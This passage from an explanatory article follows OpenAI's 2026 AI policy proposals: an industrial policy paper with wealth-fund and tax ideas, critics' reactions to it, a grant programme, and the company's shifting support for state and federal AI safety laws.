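In Chicago, he described AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that now underlies almost all knowledge work. Earlier, in Kyoto, after Center made the same comparison, he had called it instructive because schools, hospitals and banks would each adopt AI at their own pace. In Chicago he also argued that 2025 had been the year of AI and coding and that 2026 was the year of AI and science. He borrowed a phrase from the researcher Gašper Beguš, calling AI "a metal detector of hypotheses", and saying it speeds up discovery by showing scientists where to look. OpenAI was working with universities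 on unsolved problems in mathematics and physics.

Hairston also pointed the students to OpenAI's paper on industrial policy, published ten days earlier, and to a grant programme for outside researchers who wanted to test the paper's assumptions, especially about lost jobs and the concentration of AI's benefits. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists the proposals, which the company's policy and research teams wrote together. The economic proposals include shifting taxes from wages towards capital and expanding welfare automatically when disruption from AI passes a set threshold. The safety proposals include audits of the most capable models, a system for reporting incidents and an international network of AI institutes.

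The best-known proposal is a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The paper does not specify how it would be funded. In *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels notes that Altman has suggested elsewhere that large companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. Gardels thought the paper was more ambitious than anything politicians had produced.

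Other readers were less impressed. Salvaggio (2026) titled his response *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported several more reactions. Soribel Feliz, a former US Senate adviser, said that she had heard the same ideas at nine Senate forums on AI and that the hard part was building ways to carry them out. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called the paper public relations that gave cover to "regulatory nihilism", arguing that such large changes would need serious political effort. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that has clashed with OpenAI, found the paper more concrete than the company's earlier ones and liked its ideas on audits and incident reports.

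Feliz's complaint also applies to Hairston's 2023 remarks in Kyoto, where he called for sharing AI's value widely without explaining how. The 2026 paper does at least name some mechanisms.

More than 400 people and organisations responded to the call, and in August OpenAI chose 14 projects for grants, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The projects share $1 million, or about $71,000 each on average, plus up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. The Tax Foundation will study how AI could change the sources of government revenue, and the Progressive Policy Institute will design an insurance scheme for people whose whole occupation declines. The projects cover the United States, the European Union, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea, but no African country. Results are due in 2027.

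### OpenAI's policy agenda in 2026

OpenAI's June 2026 policy agenda contains the kind of answer Sibal had wanted. It supports California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, state laws that deal with public reporting on catastrophic risks, protection for whistleblowers and penalties for developers that neglect safety. OpenAI also wants Congress to pass a national framework under which a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to evaluate the most capable models. Federal law would then override state laws on the same risks.

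Parts of the agenda fit what Hairston said in Kyoto. The strictest proposals still apply to frontier models, and separate sections deal with particular harms, such as deepfakes and risks to teenagers. The international part has changed more, since Hairston had spoken of global collaboration among countries with very different needs, while under the agenda the US government would take a leading role in setting common standards. The agenda has no section on the languages that OpenAI's models handle badly.

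Naming laws also leaves open how strong they should be. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) sets out the company's federal plan in more detail. Under that plan, the federal evaluator could not block a model's release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a regime in which the government could. The institute, a think tank, also received one of OpenAI's August grants.

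OpenAI supports the RAISE Act, but Calvin told Goldman that Leading the Future, a political group whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had campaigned against the law's main sponsor, Alex Bores. Calvin hoped the industrial policy paper meant OpenAI would stop attacking politicians who proposed policies it now endorsed.

The company went further in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and backed four more California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors. He wrote that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills but had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. He also wanted compatible international rules on when developers should slow down or stop. This answered the shutdown question much more fully than Hairston had in Kyoto. Neither the June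 agenda nor Lehane's article mentions Hairston, so his part in the change is unknown.
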